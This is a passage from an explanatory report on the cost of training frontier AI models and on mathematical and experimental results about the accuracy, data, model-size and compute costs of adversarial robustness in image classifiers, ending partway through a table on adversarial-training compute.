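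The staff figures are the weakest part of the study. Cottier and colleagues counted staff from published contributor lists, and for three of the four models assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of a full-time job on the project. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Energy is a small share of the total and has little effect on who can afford a large run, although early complaints about training cost focused on electricity and carbon.

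Epoch AI has kept a table of these estimates in 2023 dollars. The last column below divides its costs by its compute figures.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOPs) | Estimated cost | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | about $6 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | about $2 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | about $1.3 million |
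| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | about $1 million |

The price of computation fell roughly sixfold in five years, while the cost of the most expensive training run in the table rose 250-fold. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run that reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs costs about $10 million, so many companies far from the frontier could cross it.

### Has anyone spent a billion dollars on one run?

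Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The forecast starts from GPT-4, which cost $40 million in March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year for 3.8 years multiplies that cost by 28, to $1.1 billion.

The best public test so far is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, also gives $490 million. The match is less reassuring than it looks because both calculations start from the same chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

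If the estimate of Grok 4's cost is right, training costs grew faster than forecast. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4 would have put the most expensive run at about $300 million in July 2025. The highest cost instead grew by a factor of about 3 a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Even at the slower rate, starting from Grok 4, it would reach $1 billion around May 2026 and $1.8 billion by the start of 2027.

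It is not publicly known whether any company has spent that much. Epoch's cost table has no model from 2026. Its latest entry for OpenAI is GPT-4, its latest for Google is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, and it has none for Anthropic. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that it cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, about what Grok 4 had already cost. The public record therefore stops at about half a billion dollars, at least partly because the companies with the strongest models don't publish the information needed to estimate their costs.

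Indirect evidence suggests that the record is out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. It does not specify which models that rate covers, but its other figures give a similar one. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and computation per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. The dashboard also estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A developer that could use all of that capacity at Grok 4's efficiency would need about a week to use as many chip-hours as Grok 4's training did.

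Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic could therefore pay for a billion-dollar training run, though the spending isn't evidence that it has, because much of the money goes on answering users. The forecast will probably come true, and may have already.

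The trend could break if training runs stop getting longer. Longer runs provided part of the growth in compute, and Epoch AI found that their length had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier models will reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. After that, developers will have to buy more chips or accept slower growth. The trend could also break if a company finds a cheaper way to make a better model. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. OpenAI seems to have got better returns from extra post-training, the work on a model after its main training run, than from another large increase in size.

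### Why published figures differ

The three figures for GPT-4 measure different things. The final run used about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity. Hardware for all of development, including experiments, came to about $90 million. Buying the cluster would have cost about $800 million, though it kept most of its value for use on the next model. The lower figures are the relevant ones for judging whether GPT-4 was a good investment, while the $800 million is what a company would need upfront to compete without renting hardware.

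Estimates also differ because some use cloud rental prices and others use what the hardware costs its owner. IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets* repeats a figure of about $192 million for Gemini Ultra from Stanford's AI Index, which uses cloud prices. Cottier and colleagues estimate $30 million for the same model. They valued Google's chips at about $5,000 each, an estimate of what a chip costs Google, while the rental price includes profit for the cloud business. A reader who takes GPT-4's cost from one source and Gemini's from the other will get a badly wrong idea of which company spent more.

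Estimates differ most depending on whether they count one training run or a company's whole research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

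By that measure, the total cost behind a final run is about four to ten times the price of the run itself, well above Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2. But the two estimates count different work. Denain and Wu include everything a company calls research, much of which will benefit later models, and they measure dollars rather than FLOPs. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in computation is probably smaller.

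### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for supposedly training a leading model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from its own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The main training run took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2,788,000 hours cost $5.576 million.

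That number is plausible for what it covers, without assuming a secret breakthrough or a false report. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. By the 6ND rule, training 37 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a somewhat different calculation to get 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

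People misunderstood what DeepSeek's training cost figure left out. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the public reaction for the misunderstanding, not DeepSeek, which had explained the figure's limits.

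In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the rest for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. These are the firm's own estimates, and they overstate the cost of V3 if read as its price, because DeepSeek shares its chips with the hedge fund that founded it and uses them for trading and for answering users as well as for research.

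A fairer figure probably lies in between. If DeepSeek's final run used the same share of its research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $60 million. This is a rough guess, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows the share. But it suggests that a competitor with $6 million and no previous research could not have built the model.

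*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports the time and hardware used rather than a dollar cost. On 1,024 H100 GPUs, 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter model. Part of that time went on post-training, which a table of pretraining hours would leave out. The developers had to try several post-training settings because the theory is less developed. One search used 1,024 GPUs for 36 hours to choose a learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Unstable hardware stretched another search over several days.

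### Last year's frontier gets cheaper

The strongest objection to worrying about cost is that any given level of performance soon becomes affordable. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to IBTimes Singapore, the AI Index reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. These figures are only indirect evidence that training has become cheaper, because they are prices for using a model and also fall when competition cuts profits. Patel and colleagues, for example, suspected that DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers.

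The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls because chips improve and because developers find ways to use less computation. The second effect, called algorithmic progress, is hard to measure. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 4-fold a year, and a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that it can fall 10-fold. After two years, the same capability would need a sixteenth of the original compute at the first rate and a hundredth at the second.

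The cost of matching today's best model can fall while the cost of training the newest one rises. As a rough calculation, suppose the best model costs $490 million to train today, algorithms improve 4-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold a year. Matching that model will then cost about $82 million after one year and $14 million after two. If algorithms instead improve 10-fold a year, it will cost about $33 million and $2 million. If spending at the frontier rises 3.5-fold a year, the newest model will cost about $1.7 billion after one year and $6 billion after two.

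Leading companies use the same improvements as their followers, but they prefer better models to lower costs. Patel and colleagues report Amodei's view that companies quickly reinvest any savings in larger models because more capable models are so valuable. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where the cost of computation is falling sharply but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising.

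DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how quickly followers can reduce training costs. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most tests. Some of the gap in GPU-hours is due to Meta's choice of a design that uses all the model's parameters for every token, so the 11-fold saving in five months is not a reliable guide to future savings.

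Followers also save by reading what worked for the leaders, or by training their own models on a leader's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If copying replaced most experiments, final runs should take a larger share of a follower's compute. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. Epoch AI doubts, in an essay on whether poorer companies can keep up, that this kind of learning makes up for a ten-fold gap in compute. Even a company that knew exactly what to do would need about three months for a new run, and the leader would keep improving its models in that time.

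Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. This helps robustness research a good deal, because outsiders can test attacks on a model nearly as capable as the newest ones without paying to train one.

### Who can afford such runs

Very few organisations can train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the five laboratories with the most compute in late 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to another Epoch AI analysis, and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Google's figure is much less certain because the company also uses its chips for other products and rents them out.

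Training compute is even more concentrated by country. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. The database only covers models that Epoch considers notable and whose compute it could estimate, so this finding describes the largest runs and not AI research as a whole.

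Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that the largest laboratories plan to build infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits, though it doubts that a lack of finance will stop them soon. Cottier and colleagues suggest that safety may be easier to coordinate if only a handful of companies develop these models, but they also worry that the public would have little oversight. The lack of oversight seems the more serious consideration, since outsiders cannot even find out what the models cost.

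Public programmes work on a much smaller scale. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the EuroHPC supercomputers in Europe give researchers time on shared machines. BLOOM was trained with a grant of this kind. More recently, Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on a national supercomputer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the model's 70-billion-parameter version at about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is about two months of training and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly one-eightieth of Grok 4's compute. The same 4,096 chips would need almost seven years to supply Grok 4's chip-hours.

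Adapting an existing open model is far cheaper. The same guide lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Singapore's national AI programme adapted to Southeast Asian languages with about 76,000 chip-hours, or $150,000 at $2 an hour. Public money can also pay for controlled experiments if the models are well behind the frontier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of training Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, so training it once with a defence and once without would cost around $5.5 million, even if the defence added no computation. The same pair of runs at the scale of Grok 4 would cost nearly $1 billion.

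## Mathematical results on what robustness must cost

An experiment can show how much accuracy current methods lose and how many resources they need to make a model robust, but someone may later find a better method. A proof can rule that out, though only for the data and attacker it assumes. Researchers have proved such results about clean accuracy, training data, model size and computation. All of the proofs concern data much simpler than photographs, so most of the disagreement is about how closely real data resembles the data in the proofs.

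### Accuracy: one reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the best-known argument that a robust model may have to be less accurate. They invented a task with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features.

- The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. In their main example $p$ is 0.95.
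- Each of the other $d$ features comes from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages only the weak features therefore beats one that uses only the reliable feature.

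Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features are then distributed exactly as if the label were −1, and their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

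Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

1. In 50 of the unaltered inputs, the reliable feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. A clean accuracy of 99% allows ten mistakes, so the classifier has to side with the weak features in at least 40 of these 50 conflicts, or 80%.
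2. The attacker reverses the weak features in all 1,000 inputs. In 950 of them the reliable feature is still right. To the classifier, these inputs look just like the earlier conflicts with the classes swapped, so it sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time and is now wrong. It gets at most 190 right.
3. In the remaining 50, all the evidence now points to the wrong class. A classifier that used its ten permitted mistakes on the conflicts gets every one of these wrong.

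The total is 190 out of 1,000. Using the permitted mistakes on other inputs would only lower it.

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so robustness on this task lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points. More training data cannot reduce this loss, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this mechanism in real images, using linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the attacker's budget. Robust training can therefore make a model discard useful but fragile evidence, although the experiment does not show that no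 better model was possible.

### The adjustable balance in TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to change the classifier's answer. If a classifier mislabels 15 of 100 images and an attacker can make it mislabel another 30, its robust error is 45%.

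This equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an example in which the two parts conflict. They divided the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as wide as the attacker's budget and alternated the two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

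They turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'}\,L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for an unaltered input $x$, $x'$ is any version of $x$ within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attacker can move the output from $f(x)$, whether or not $f(x)$ was correct.

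The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The method approaches ordinary training as the weight nears zero. A very large weight rewards a network for never changing its answer, as the constant classifier does on the stripes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because it trains only on the attacked inputs and their correct labels.

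The second term does not contain the label $y$, so TRADES can also train for stability on unlabelled images. TRADES does require PGD to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image, because the second term is at its minimum at the unaltered image and its gradient there is zero.

### Whether the accuracy trade-off is inherent

In both examples the classes overlap or touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is true of real images. For each training image they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

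| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

An attacker can make two images identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack budget. No dataset in the table contains a pair that close, after Yang and colleagues removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from the last two. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, and the attacker can change each value in either image by at most 8 steps.

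They then proved that if every two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the cat class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

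This argument is a direct response to Tsipras and colleagues. Their task uses normal distributions, which extend without limit, so some inputs from different classes lie arbitrarily close together. Their bound also applies only when the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off on image datasets comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

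Their proof has a weakness: it requires the classifier to know every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, the nearest equivalent is to copy the label of the training image that is most similar pixel by pixel, but that image often shows a different kind of object. Yang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had measured only datasets, which are samples of the full range of images. As a proof of concept, they built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but they did not claim to know how to train such a network by existing methods.

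Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, some of a model's accuracy may still come from fragile features, which robust training will remove. The two results are compatible because one proves a conflict in a particular artificial task, while the other gives good evidence that the usual datasets contain no such conflict at the usual perturbation budgets. Neither result shows what a network can learn from the available images.

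Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) addressed that gap in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They started by noting that the attacker's changes are supposed to be invisible, so a person looking at the images is already an accurate and robust classifier. This is mostly right, although Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that people score below machines on some benchmarks. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a trade-off can appear even when a perfect classifier exists and all the extra training examples have correct labels.

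A small version of the example has only two features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict a number. The true weights are 1 and 0. The training data seen so far contain no information about either weight, and the learner always picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to 0.

1. Add one correct example in which both features equal 1. The right answer is 1.
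2. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong.
3. Suppose the features vary independently around zero, and the second has nine times the variance of the first. In units of the first feature's variance, the average squared error was 1 before the extra example. Now it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5.

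Fitting a correct example made the model's predictions worse because the example did not determine how much weight each feature should get, and training set the weights badly. Adversarial training images can have a similar effect by making a network fit local detail before it has enough data to learn the overall pattern. In the linear case, the harm disappears once the examples cover every direction in which inputs can vary.

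This explanation attributes the trade-off to limited data, so extra data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and a second model then trains robustly on those inputs and the original examples. They proved that with unlimited unlabelled data, this method lowers robust error to the level of clean error in linear regression without noise, and does so without raising clean error. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 91.8% clean accuracy, while ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4%. That gap of 4.6 points compares with 7.9 points without the extra images.

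The two groups also reported opposite trends as they added labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Min and colleagues proved in 2020, for a simple model with a weak attacker, that the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero, so the two groups may have measured different parts of the same curve. Min and colleagues also found that no amount of data removes the loss when the attacker is strong enough to change the true label.

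This evidence only weakly supports the claim that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy on ordinary image datasets. There is much stronger support for the claim that it reduces accuracy when the training set is limited and only known methods are used, which may be more relevant to someone paying to train a model.

### Data: a requirement that grows with dimension

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Three of them, including Aleksander Mądry, also worked on the reliable-feature example, but this proof uses different artificial data. Here a robust and accurate classifier does exist, but it is hard to find from examples.

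Each input is $y\theta$ plus noise, where $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown numbers of typical size 1. The noise in each feature is much larger, of order $d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues showed that a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner classifies a new input by whether it correlates positively or negatively with that example.

The following rough calculation, which ignores constants, shows why an attacker defeats this template and why averaging more examples repairs it.

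1. The true pattern contributes about 1 to the correlation for each feature, so about $d$ in total.
2. The noise in the template multiplies the noise in the new input, which gives about $\sqrt{d}$ per feature. These products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{d}\times\sqrt{d}=d$. The model's constants keep this smaller than the true signal.
3. An attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the template. Nothing cancels, so the damage is $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the template's entries, or about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. It exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$.
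4. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the template's noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the damage falls by the same factor. The signal wins again when $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is nearly the best any learning method can do. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always naming the same class. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of a 224 × 224 colour photograph would multiply the number of examples needed by seven. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) credits Bhagoji and colleagues with later extending the result to other measures of attack size.

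The theorem describes how the data requirement grows, but it cannot be used to calculate how many more images CIFAR-10 needs. With 3,072 features and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the formula predicts that robustness requires no extra data, because the budget is just under the level at which one example stops being enough. This prediction relies on the model's assumption that the classes differ by about twice the full brightness range in every feature, which is impossible in real images. When the differences are smaller, perturbations of the same size do more harm.

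Schmidt and colleagues also described a case in which robustness needs no extra data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two before using it. This undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one training example is again enough. A linear classifier without the rounding step still needs many more. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against a budget of 0.1. How much extra data robustness needs therefore depends on the data and the kind of model, and success on MNIST is a poor guide to success on photographs.

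In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argued that a shortage of data is probably not the main reason for adversarial examples. They proved that if a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Schmidt and colleagues' task involves about $2^d$ possible patterns, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough, which is more than the proven minimum but not prohibitive. However, their method may have to test every candidate, which can take too long to be feasible.

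### Model size: the law of robustness

A model with $n$ parameters can usually fit $n$ training examples, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly takes far more parameters. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A model with a small Lipschitz constant is hard to attack because a small change to the input cannot change the output much.

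Leaving out constants and logarithms, their result is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of values in each input, and $p$ the number of parameters. It applies to any model that fits noisy training labels clearly better than the noise should allow, which means that the model has memorised some of the noise. With $p=n$ the Lipschitz constant is at least about $\sqrt{d}$. To bring it down to a constant that does not grow with $d$, the model needs about $nd$ parameters.

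The proof works by counting. Take labels of +1 and −1 assigned at random.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of bell curves and spheres in many dimensions, which means that a slowly changing function has nearly the same value at almost every input. Such a function rarely comes close to +1 on some inputs and −1 on others, and the chance that it matches all $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
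2. With $N$ functions to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is at most $N$ times as large.
3. A network with $p$ parameters of reasonable size amounts to roughly $e^p$ different functions.
4. A match is therefore likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The theorem gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with that many parameters or more can still be easy to attack. It also does not rule out robustness in a smaller network.

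Bubeck and Sellke showed that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit, using a construction that stores every training image and places a smooth bump of the right height around each one. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 × 3,073 parameters, again about 154 million. The resulting function fits the training data perfectly, but it outputs zero for any image that is not close to a stored one. A smooth fit to the training set therefore does not guarantee robust accuracy on new images, which is what AutoAttack measures.

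In theory, a smaller network can also avoid the condition by not memorising noise. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training once the model's error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and cited experiments in which early stopping helped. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not help, because the theorem applies to the small network too.

It is also unclear which dimension to use. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 100, an illustrative figure, CIFAR-10 would require 5 million parameters instead of 154 million. On MNIST, $nd$ is 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension. Yet in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.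 Bubeck and Sellke reconciled these results with their law by assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150.

They similarly estimated that robust networks for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had at most about a billion. They called this estimate speculative, and it depends heavily on the assumed dimension. ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, according to one study they cite. Multiplying that by their count of 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

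*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves the law for models with several outputs and for training examples that depend on one another, among other cases. It also restates the original law with explicit constants, which makes it possible to check what the theorem guarantees for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. With its most favourable settings, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{Q}}$$

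where $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term. With $nd$ at 154 million, this forces the Lipschitz constant above 1 only if $Q$ is below about 590, and so only for networks with a few hundred parameters at most. Constants in such proofs are often much looser than they need to be, so the true threshold may be far higher. But the 154 million comes from the form of the law, and nobody has proved it as a minimum for any real network.

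Some of the law's other assumptions matter less than they seem to. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops two of them, including isoperimetry. But the choice of smoothness measure does matter. Bubeck and Sellke use straight-line distance, while the CIFAR-10 tests limit the change to each pixel value separately. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of the law also holds under that limit, but did not prove it. They also note that for two-layer networks, smoothness and small size do not conflict if smoothness is measured by the Barron norm.

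### Computation: robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. A robust classifier might not exist, finding one might take too much data, finding one might take too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm. Their main theorem shows that the computational explanation is possible.

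They constructed a classification task in $d$ dimensions with three properties.

- A simple linear rule classifies unaltered inputs accurately, and a computer can learn it quickly.
- A classifier that resists large changes also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it.
- No efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find a classifier that resists even small changes.

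To build the task, Bubeck and colleagues started with a bell curve in many dimensions and altered it along a few hidden directions. The two classes are well separated along those directions, so a classifier that used them would be robust. But the researchers shaped the two classes' distributions to match a bell curve in many of their averages, such as the mean and the variance. An algorithm that looks for patterns by computing averages detects almost nothing unusual unless it happens to test the right directions, and in high dimensions there are far too many to try.

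The proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which use the data only through approximate averages. Most standard methods fit this model, including gradient-based training of neural networks. Such an algorithm would need exponentially many queries, even if the error in each answer shrank exponentially with $d$. Buying more computing power would help little, since a modest increase in $d$ could cancel the gain.

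The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which Bubeck and colleagues expected but did not prove would fail as well. A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction with a new task that is hard for every efficient algorithm, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography is true. Some classifier for this task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, so the gap between the robustness that is possible and the robustness an efficient algorithm can achieve is about as wide as it could be.

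These results may not apply to recognising photographs, because both tasks were designed to be hard and nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles them. Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2018 also suggests that earlier defences fell short partly for lack of better algorithms. But the top RobustBench entry also used far more data and computation than those defences, so its success does not show how much a better algorithm contributed. People's ability to recognise slightly altered photographs is evidence that a robust classifier exists, but it does not show how much computation a machine would need to find one.

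## Experiments on the price of adversarial training

The proofs don't establish how much accuracy robust models lose on real photographs, so researchers have had to measure it. Since 2017 they have also greatly reduced the extra computation that adversarial training needs, but the methods that need the least can produce a model with no robustness.

### The cost of one training step

Most recent work on CIFAR-10 trains against ten-step PGD. On the simplest count, each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update that follows. A training step therefore needs eleven pairs of passes, which is 11 times the compute of ordinary training. In general, $K$ attack steps multiply the compute by $K+1$. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts attack steps in this way.

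Bartoldson and colleagues get 9 times because they leave out arithmetic that the attack doesn't need. A backward pass computes two gradients at each layer, one with respect to the layer's inputs and one with respect to its weights. Each takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The attack changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients, which halves the computation in its backward passes. Their count also includes extra passes for the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

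The table gives both counts in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass.

| Work in one training step | Simple count | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes in ten attack steps | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes in ten attack steps | 20 | 10 |
| Clean output for the attack to compare against | – | 1 |
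| Forward passes for the weight update | 1 | 2 |
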